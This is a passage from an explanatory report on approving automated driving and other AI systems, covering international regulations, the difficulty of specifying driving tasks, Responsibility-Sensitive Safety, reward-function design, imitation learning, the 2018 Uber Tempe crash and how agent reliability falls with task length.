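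The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also record that a Swiss delegate asked whether authorities that only receive another country's approval must have the competencies required to judge this evidence. The British delegate answered that only the authority granting the approval must have them. Under mutual recognition, people in many countries will therefore depend on the judgement of one authority that their own government did not choose.

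By autumn 2026, governments were already listing gaps in Regulation 185. A British paper from September identifies requirements that have no instructions for assessing them. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council found that the passage on switching off the system could be read as requiring it to begin handing over whenever the user asks, even if the user is not ready to drive. They proposed that a system with a fallback user should begin handing over only if it can establish that the user is available.

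### Who is competent and careful?

A separate guidance document, still in draft, will help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules. It is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations. The UN forum will discuss the draft in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

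A proposed amendment to this guidance largely lets manufacturers define "competent and careful". According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the phrase is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they define and apply it, allowing for differences between countries. They may compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both, and the proposal does not presume that any approach is better. Manufacturers that use data on real drivers should select and interpret it appropriately.

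Small differences between reference drivers can change whether a car meets the standard. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car hits the pedestrian. A reference driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 27.7 metres to stop and would also have hit the pedestrian, so the manufacturer could argue that the car met the standard. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in 24.2 metres and avoids the pedestrian, so the car does not meet the standard.

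A behavioural comparison could lead to yet another conclusion. If the pedestrian came from behind a parked van near a school, a careful driver might already have slowed to 30 km/h. At that speed, even the slower reference driver would stop in about 13 metres. A test that starts when the pedestrian becomes visible doesn't take into account whether the system slowed down beforehand.

This flexibility is useful because a delivery robot on quiet streets and a lorry on a motorway need different comparisons, and a fixed model of a driver could soon be out of date. But two manufacturers could compare their systems with different drivers and both claim to meet the same standard. The authority has to decide whether each choice of driver is reasonable, and the proposed guidance gives it no common threshold.

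### What each authority requires

The main rules for driving, aviation and medicine differ most in whether an authority examines the system before people use it.

| Rules | What the developer must show | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more risk than manual driving in comparable services | A national approval authority | Before sale, with reports from use afterwards |
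| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The transport secretary | Before use, with continuing supervision |
| US federal rules | Compliance with vehicle standards, none of which tests an ADS's driving ability | Nobody in advance; NHTSA can investigate | Mainly after deployment |
| California | Test results and evidence that the car can drive within its stated conditions | The Department of Motor Vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | Before each stage, with reports afterwards |
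| China | Compliance with national requirements based on the draft GTR but more detailed | The industry ministry | Before sale |
| European aviation | Controlled data and training, and adequate performance in the intended conditions | The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Before approval, with monitoring afterwards |
| US medical devices | Safety and effectiveness for the stated use | The FDA | Before sale, including for some planned changes |

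The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which predates the UN framework, covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving between fixed points on a predefined route, and parking in predefined facilities. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, added separate technical specifications for automated parking.

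A footnote in the technical annex also suggests an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on European accident data for cars, buses and lorries. That is about a quarter of the American road death rate estimated above. It is also the figure that aviation derived for all system failures together, although the aviation figure counts accidents rather than deaths. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it.

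In Britain, the company that obtains authorisation for an automated vehicle is responsible for how it drives. A vehicle with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform the technical part of approval, but the government still has to write secondary legislation on authorisation, licensing and monitoring.

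American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard requires them to show beforehand that an automated driving system drives safely. Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA collects crash reports and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In January 2026, it asked for comments on the draft regulation in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but Sidley's lawyers think the United States almost certainly will not turn it into national law. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027, and has proposed dropping the requirement for a gear display in automated vehicles without manual controls.

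States can add their own conditions. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. In October 2023, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue notices to manufacturers when driverless cars break traffic rules.

China has started by approving narrow systems. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars for use on specified roads, one at up to 50 km/h in congestion and the other at up to 80 km/h. A month later, China's delegate told the UN working party that the country's own regulation would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

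EASA bases its approach on how much authority the machine has. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Because engineers cannot trace requirements into a network's weights, EASA proposes "learning assurance", in which developers control and document the data, the training and the tests. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications on this basis, with rules for individual areas of aviation to follow.

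Approval before use also requires enough qualified assessors. Under the EU's rules for industrial machinery, independent bodies must assess safety components that use machine learning. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that there may be too few of these bodies, and find that assessors do not yet have accepted, systematic methods for this work.

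### Approving a system that changes

None of these approaches fits easily with a system that keeps learning after approval. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, which the UN vehicle forum adopted in June 2024, recommends that updates from AI functions should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). According to a further document on GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems in cars do not currently learn on the road. Developers may collect data from the fleet and retrain the model, but they must validate the new version and have it assessed again before distributing it under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates.

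Retraining a neural network can invalidate earlier evidence about it. If SMIRK's developers retrained its network to detect more pedestrians at the edge of the frame, any of the network's 7.5 million weights could change, and detection might get worse in the centre. Programmers who change one line of conventional code can often show which functions it affects and concentrate their tests there. Developers of a neural network usually can't show which behaviour retraining has affected, so they have to repeat tests that the old version passed.

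From 20 January 2027, EU machinery law requires independent assessment of safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Locherer and colleagues point out that neither this law nor the EU's AI Act defines the term. The term could cover only systems that change during use, or also those that learned from data before sale and then stayed fixed.

Under a 2022 law, manufacturers can get FDA approval for some changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device application. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

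For a retinopathy screening system like IDx-DR, such a plan might allow retraining for a new camera. The manufacturer would agree with the FDA in advance on the test images and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity, and would not release a version that fell short. It could not use the plan to add glaucoma screening, because that would be a new use. The FDA would not review each retrained version, but it would still control the task and the minimum performance required.

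In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a different arrangement for cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would audit how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data, model development, testing and control of changes. The Dutch presentation lists as an advantage that model updates would not need re-approval. This would let manufacturers correct dangerous behaviour sooner. But a good process can still produce a bad model, which an audit of the process might not reveal. The FDA's plans reduce this risk by setting a test that each new version must pass.

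The question becomes more pressing with end-to-end systems, in which one model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan raised the subject in the UN drafting group the same month. It noted that such systems can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that investigators may struggle to reproduce an error or find its cause. Updating the model could also affect any part of the driving task. Japan proposed that the group identify the problems before deciding whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. According to the timetable on GlobalAutoRegs, the group expects to produce draft amendments to the UN rules by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029.

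## Why can the task not be written down in full?

Before an automated car can be approved, its developers have to decide what it should do. People seldom need to spell this out to one another. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A human driver given that goal fills in the details on the way, but a machine has to settle them without the driver's understanding of the context.

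The task exists at three levels, and each step down can leave something out. The broadest level is what people want from the car, which nobody has written down completely. Lawmakers, standards bodies and developers write part of this down as requirements. For a system that learns, developers then turn the requirements into something a computer can calculate, usually a set of examples to copy or a reward, a score the system is trained to increase.

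In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour they specify. They trace it to three causes: surroundings too complex and changeable to describe in advance, a system that is complex and hard to predict, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. For example, traffic rules could stay incomplete as long as a human driver interpreted them.

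### Crossing a solid line

Burton and colleagues mention the familiar case of a driver crossing a solid centre line to get round an obstacle. People want the driver to get past without endangering anyone or blocking the street for no reason.

Britain's Highway Code gives exact conditions for crossing double white lines where the nearer line is solid. If crossing is necessary and the road is clear, a driver may cross to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less.

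A programmer can code 10 mph as a comparison between two numbers, but "stationary vehicle" is harder to specify. A delivery van whose driver has left is stationary, but so is the last car in a queue at a red light, and a car that pulled out to pass the queue could meet oncoming traffic with no gap to return to. Human drivers tell the two apart by hazard lights, an open door or the traffic signal ahead. "Necessary" is harder still, because it depends on how long the van will stay.

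Many cyclists ride at 12 mph, so a car that strictly obeyed the rule would follow one for the whole length of the line. Burton and colleagues point out that other drivers may not expect a car to follow the rules so strictly, and that one of them could run into the back of it.

The third level can depart from both the wish and the rule. Recordings of human drivers will show many of them crossing the line to pass a cyclist riding at 12 mph, and a network trained to copy them will probably do so too. If the developers instead use a reward that deducts five points for crossing the line and one for each second of delay, the car will cross whenever it expects to wait longer than five seconds, even if the law forbids it. The developers may never have discussed whether five seconds was the right limit.

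### Why the gap grows

A car under the UN's original lane-keeping rules never faced this decision, because it could not leave its lane and a barrier separated it from oncoming traffic. Once the task includes ordinary streets, developers have to specify how the car treats the line, the van, the cyclist and the oncoming traffic, and what it does when those rules conflict. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and a hundred rules form 4,950. Most pairs will never conflict, but someone has to find the ones that do.

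City streets also change. Burton and colleagues expect new kinds of vehicle to appear and people to behave differently as they get used to automated cars. For example, pedestrians who learn that these cars always stop might step out more often, which would make a specification based on their earlier behaviour out of date.

Developers can reduce the gap by narrowing the task, as they did with the first approved systems. Burton and colleagues point out that limiting the task makes a system less useful. They suggest that developers may relax the limits gradually as evidence accumulates, and they expect the specification to need changes after cars are in use.

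The trolley problem, in which a driver must choose whom to kill, has received more public attention than the dilemma of the solid line. Burton and colleagues consider it unhelpful for design. Developers would not specify such a choice, because they try to keep the car out of these situations by making it drive cautiously and anticipate danger. The solid line is a more realistic difficulty because drivers meet it on ordinary journeys.

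### Ranking rules and formalising the law

Developers can deal with conflicting rules by ranking them. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at the driverless car company nuTonomy proposed doing this with "rulebooks". The software scores each possible path by how badly it breaks each rule. When it compares two paths, it prefers the one that breaks the more important rule less badly.

Suppose a self-driving car's rules are ranked so that it must first avoid collisions, then stay on the correct side of a solid line, then make progress. It will wait behind a parked van for as long as the van is there, because no delay can outweigh crossing the line. If the developers swap the last two rules, the car will cross the line even to pass a van that is about to drive off. They could require the car to wait 20 seconds first, but they would have to invent that number. Censi and colleagues allow some pairs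 of rules to remain unranked so that they can be settled later, perhaps differently in each country, but developers or regulators still have to settle them.

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates German motorway rules into temporal logic, which can express conditions that must hold at every moment or within a certain time. For example, a car must always keep a safe distance from the one ahead, except for a short period after another car cuts in. A computer can check a recorded drive against this rule. But the researchers had to supply the length of the exception and a formula for "safe distance", because the law leaves both to drivers and courts.

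*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses a logic of obligation and permission to distinguish aggressive driving, which a car must avoid, from assertive driving, which it may choose. It formalises Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rather than general traffic law. This smaller set of rules is the best-known attempt to express careful driving in mathematics.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems. RSS is based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts interpret "reasonable" case by case, so RSS offers an interpretation that a computer can calculate.

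It is based on five rules. A car must not run into the one ahead or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it cannot see far. It must also avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

For the rule about the car ahead, RSS defines a safe following distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.
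- v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car assumes of the car ahead.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, if it is accelerating. The third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last subtracts the stopping distance of the car ahead.

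Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes one second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe distance is 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16, or 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, which is 56.5 metres.

The proof that this distance prevents a collision tracks the gap over time. While the gap is larger than d, the rear car may drive without restriction. Once the gap becomes too small, the rear car must keep its acceleration at or below a for the response time and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The two cars cannot collide in the meantime because the formula allows for the worst that either may do under these assumptions. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes safe again, so it covers the whole drive. With several cars nearby, the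 software calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each of them and applies the strictest.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the mathematics for movement along the lane. Deciding which numbers to put into the formula is harder.

| Assumption changed from the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
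| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| The rear car responds in half a second | 40.4 m |
| The car ahead might brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| The car ahead might stop instantly | 81.5 m |

The proof holds for every row. British drivers learn to leave a gap of at least two seconds, which is 40 metres at this speed. With an assumed braking rate of 6 m/s², the car can follow more closely than that. With 4 m/s², it has to stay well back, and other drivers may fill the gap. How carefully the car drives therefore depends on the values chosen for ρ, a, b and B, and the proof does not settle what those values should be.

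It also holds only if the assumptions do. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a rear car following at 56.5 metres could hit it at about 23 km/h. This would happen if the rear car accelerated for the full second and then braked no harder than the rules require.

The right values also change with the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that varying conditions, and uncertainty about them, make it hard to guarantee safety without making the car overcautious. Suppose the rear car is on packed snow and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the car ahead has reached a cleared stretch and can brake at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 117 metres, twice the original figure. To use that figure, the rear car has to know that it is on snow and that the car ahead is on cleared road. If it always assumed the worst, it would leave 117 metres even when the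 road was dry.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on assumptions, but argue that nobody can drive without them. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if all the cars around it swerve towards it, and the only way to rule this out is to stay parked. They want regulators to set the values used in these assumptions, because they determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. The UN's cut-in rule does this in a small way by fixing a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

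A standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) addresses part of the problem. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), standard 2846 sets out a minimum set of assumptions about how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians can reasonably be expected to move in common scenarios. IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) explains that developers need these assumptions because a car that relies only on traffic rules cannot navigate safely and naturally among other people. IEEE (2024) followed with guidance on choosing values for the assumptions and validating the choice. Two developers can therefore consider the same assumptions and choose different values, but they must write those values down, and a regulator can compare them.

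RSS also helps with part of the solid-line case. For two cars approaching each other in the same lane, the safe distance is the sum of the distances each needs to respond and stop. The car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. Suppose the automated car is passing a parked van and another car is approaching, both at 10 m/s. Each may accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second before braking. The oncoming car then brakes at 3 m/s² and the automated car at 6 m/s², so they need 35 metres and 23 metres, or 58 in total. If the automated car spends three seconds in the oncoming lane, each car also travels 30 metres. The automated car should therefore pull out only if it can see about 118 metres of clear road.

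This gives "clear" an exact meaning, once people agree on the numbers. It does not settle whether passing the van is necessary. The calculation also depends on the car's sensors and networks detecting the oncoming car, which proving the formula does not guarantee.

### What the reward function rewards

Some developers try to avoid writing detailed rules by using reinforcement learning. The system tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes those that lead to a higher total reward more likely. However, the reward function, which calculates the reward, is also a specification. For a self-driving car, it might include the distance travelled, the time taken and any collisions, and the car's behaviour depends on how the designers weighted each item.

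In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. They devised eight simple checks for finding flaws in a reward function. One check compares the score for a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with the score for a car that stays safely parked. Almost everyone would prefer the car to stay parked. But in seven of the nine papers that gave enough information to calculate both scores, the reward function scored the crash higher.

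Suppose a reward function gives a car 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts 20 points for a crash. Crashing halfway scores 50 − 20 = 30 points, which is more than the zero points for staying parked.

Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn a higher average score. If the penalty in the example rises to 150 points, a crash halfway scores −100 and a completed trip scores 100. Driving and staying parked then score the same on average when half of all trips end in a crash, which is one crash every 15 kilometres. The designers would have to set the penalty at ten million points to require a million kilometres between crashes.

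All nine reward functions scored driving above parking, even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Specialists can therefore publish a reward function without noticing that it contradicts an obvious preference. The reviewed papers describe research prototypes, one of them for a racing game, so the results do not show how commercial cars are trained.

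Low crash penalties have a practical purpose. If the penalty is too high, a system that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches the level people want.

Designers also reward habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this. One deducted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Another rewarded staying in the centre of a racing track, and its developers reported that this kept the cars from taking the best line.

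Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their reward functions. All eight had adjusted the function by trial and error until the car behaved as they wanted. Trial and error can fix faults the designers see in the simulator, but it gives little reason to expect good behaviour in situations they never tried.

### Learning from people

Developers can instead train a network to copy recorded human drivers. The loss measures how much the network's steering and speed differ from the human's in the same situation. Nobody has to write a rule for edging into a queue or waving a pedestrian across, because the network can learn such customs from the recordings.

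A model trained on recordings of human driving can also pick up bad habits. Many people speed, follow too closely or roll through stop signs, and the training loss counts these as correct answers. Developers can filter the recordings, but they then need the definition of good driving that they had hoped to avoid writing.

Recordings also contain few serious mistakes, so the network has little chance to learn how to recover from them. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, of the self-driving car company Waymo, reported in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that copying alone was not enough for complex driving, even with 30 million examples. They added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course, and extra penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The penalties brought back written requirements alongside the copied behaviour.

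Data can also fall short by leaving out information that a doctor would have. Burton and colleagues discuss the AI Clinician, a system that learned from hospital records to recommend fluids and blood pressure drugs for intensive care patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 states using 48 recorded variables, and favours treatments that are likely to lead to better-scoring states. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the system might recommend more fluid for a patient who, as a doctor could see, already has too much. More records of the same kind would not help, because they would lack the same information.

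Burton and colleagues conclude that machine learning moves the specification problem without solving it. Developers no longer have to define a pedestrian, but they have to show that what the network classifies as a pedestrian matches what they mean by the word. In one example, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame, but only 26% in the next, where it gives a road sign a higher probability. The two frames look the same to a human. Developers have to specify what the rest of the software should do when this happens.

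### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no pedestrian crossing. An employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

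| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
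| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. This was a reliability problem, and the design made its consequences much worse. Whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It then often assumed that she was standing still, or that she would travel along the lane she was in, as a vehicle or bicycle normally does.

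The NTSB found that the design of Uber's self-driving software did not provide for jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned likely goals to vehicles and bicycles but not to pedestrians away from a crossing. It might still have predicted that a pedestrian would cross there, but only from the person's movement and only if it had kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Avoiding someone who crosses in the wrong place is an obvious requirement, but the developers had not fully built it into the design.

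A better prediction could have prevented the crash. The car was still 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before it hit her. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up only gradually. Even with a one-second delay before braking, a car braking within these limits at that speed would stop in about 62 metres.

The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the software to hold back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the supervising employee took over. The employee received no alert when this second began. When it ended, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown, and did not allow full braking just to reduce the force of the impact.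 The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

This design relied on the employee to notice a hazard and brake. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB considered that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

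The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency among them. Other factors were the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, crossing the road, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

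Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. Afterwards, the company changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while the software was driving. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, but the developers had revised it knowing which situation it had to handle.

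## Why does reliability fall as tasks become longer and more varied?

Developers can correct a missing requirement once they know about it, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. But a system can fail too often even when everyone agrees on what it should do, and it usually fails more often as its task grows. A longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake, and a mistake can take it into situations that its training did not cover, where it is likely to make more. A more varied task contains more kinds of situation, most of which are rare.

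### Length

Suppose a system has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, and a single failure ruins the task. The probability of getting through a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ (lambda) is the failure rate. A system that gets through 99% of single minutes gets through a full hour 55% of the time, and through eight hours less than 1% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this formula to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a code editor. He used data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to agents and fitted a curve to the agents' success rates. An agent's 50%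 time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. If the failure rate is constant, this horizon is a half-life, and two results follow. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the horizon for any success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 times the 50% horizon.

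In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be at least 5 hours, but METR's figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table treats 16 hours as exact and shows what three curves would imply. METR fits log-logistic curves. Under the Weibull curve, a standard one for failure data, the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The log-logistic and Weibull curves in the table also match METR's 80% figure.

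| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 16 s | 4 s |

By extrapolation, an agent that completes half of all two-day tasks might reach 99.9% only on tasks that take a person a minute and a half, or a few seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used. METR (2026) also acknowledges, in a note on the method's limitations, that it reads the 50% and 80% horizons off one curve with two adjustable parameters, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

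### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon) was four to six times its 80% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate predicts about three times. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published by Ord in February 2026, withdrew his original hypothesis of a constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that every model's failure rate seemed to fall as the task went on. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than a constant rate predicts, and worse on short ones. The Weibull curve gave 99% horizons one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve did, and the data were not enough to tell which was right, so Ord concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

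Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour on half the tasks and 1 per hour on the other half. Its success rate falls from 100% to 64% over the first hour of task length, but between ten and eleven hours it loses only about 10% of what remains, because almost all the tasks it still completes are from the easier half. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. METR's data contain this kind of mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

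Zhao therefore compares repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, with probability e^(−2λ). If the two shorter runs both succeed more often than the longer one does, the failure rate rises with task length. In METR's older data, the five most capable models all showed this pattern. In the newer data, three of the five models that Zhao could test the same way showed it, but none of ten did when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. The method assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, and the data cannot confirm either assumption.

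*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested the effect of length more directly, by varying the length of one kind of task, in an experiment with 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by roughly the same proportion with each added step, as a constant failure rate predicts. In the other eight, success dropped sharply past a certain length, and strong models stayed almost perfect until then. Short tests of such a model would not reveal the drop.

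People may lose reliability more slowly than machines as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, although the curve could also result from mixing people of different ability.

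All these figures come from computer tasks, mostly in software, rather than from driving. The formula applies to driving if distance replaces time, but the risk should then be calculated over a fleet's total distance rather than a single trip. Suppose an automated car causes one serious crash per million kilometres. A passenger on a 15-kilometre trip has a 99.9985% chance of avoiding one. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving 300 kilometres a day, has a 26% chance of causing at least one crash on any given day and an 88% chance over a week.

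### Errors that lead to more errors

In a system trained to imitate people, one mistake often makes the next more likely, whereas the constant-rate formula assumes that mistakes are independent. For example, recordings of good drivers mostly show a car near the centre of its lane. If the network steers slightly wrong and the car drifts half a metre, the network receives a view that is rare in the recordings, so its next action is less reliable and may take the car further off course.

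Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the system departs from its teacher's action with probability ε (epsilon) in the situations that the teacher encounters, and each mistake costs at most one point. Over T steps,

expected cost of the system ≤ expected cost of the teacher + T²ε

The bound grows with T² because an early mistake can spoil every later step. A first mistake at step t can affect up to T − t + 1 steps. Summing over all t and multiplying by ε gives about T²ε/2, which is within the bound.

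Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second, and one in every thousand differs from what the human would do. Over ten seconds, or 100 steps, independent mistakes would add up to 0.1 on average, while the bound allows 100² × 0.001, or 10. Over 20 seconds, the first figure doubles to 0.2 and the second quadruples to 40. The bound describes the worst case, and a car that steers back after a small error will do much better. But we can't tell from the error rate on recordings whether the car will recover, because the recordings contain only situations the human encountered.

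Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy in 2011. Developers let the trained system act, ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, add these answers to the training data and train it again. After several rounds, the data include the system's own typical mistakes and how to recover from them. The performance lost relative to the expert then grows in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, provided that recovering from one mistake loses only a limited amount. In a kart-racing game, a driver trained this way stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds, whereas adding more recordings of the expert did not solve the problem.

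On a real road, this remedy would mean letting a poorly trained car make mistakes in traffic, so developers use simulators or create the drift artificially, as Waymo's researchers did for ChauffeurNet. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no new expert answers. The model predicts a road user's next movement, and the simulation carries out whichever of the model's most likely choices is closest to the recording. The model therefore trains from slightly wrong positions that it produced itself, while the recording still supplies the right answer. With this training, a model with 7 million weights produced more realistic simulated traffic than a 102-million-weight model from the same family without it, although realistic simulated traffic is a much weaker requirement than safe driving on a road.

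### Rare situations

Even a system that recovers well from its mistakes must handle road situations that are individually rare but can be common as a group. For example, 20 conditions that may each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness, roadworks, a siren and a child near the kerb, can combine in 2²⁰ ways, which is more than a million. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, any particular set of three occurs with the other 17 absent only once in about 19,000 moments. But there are 1,140 such sets, so exactly three of the conditions coincide about 6% of the time.

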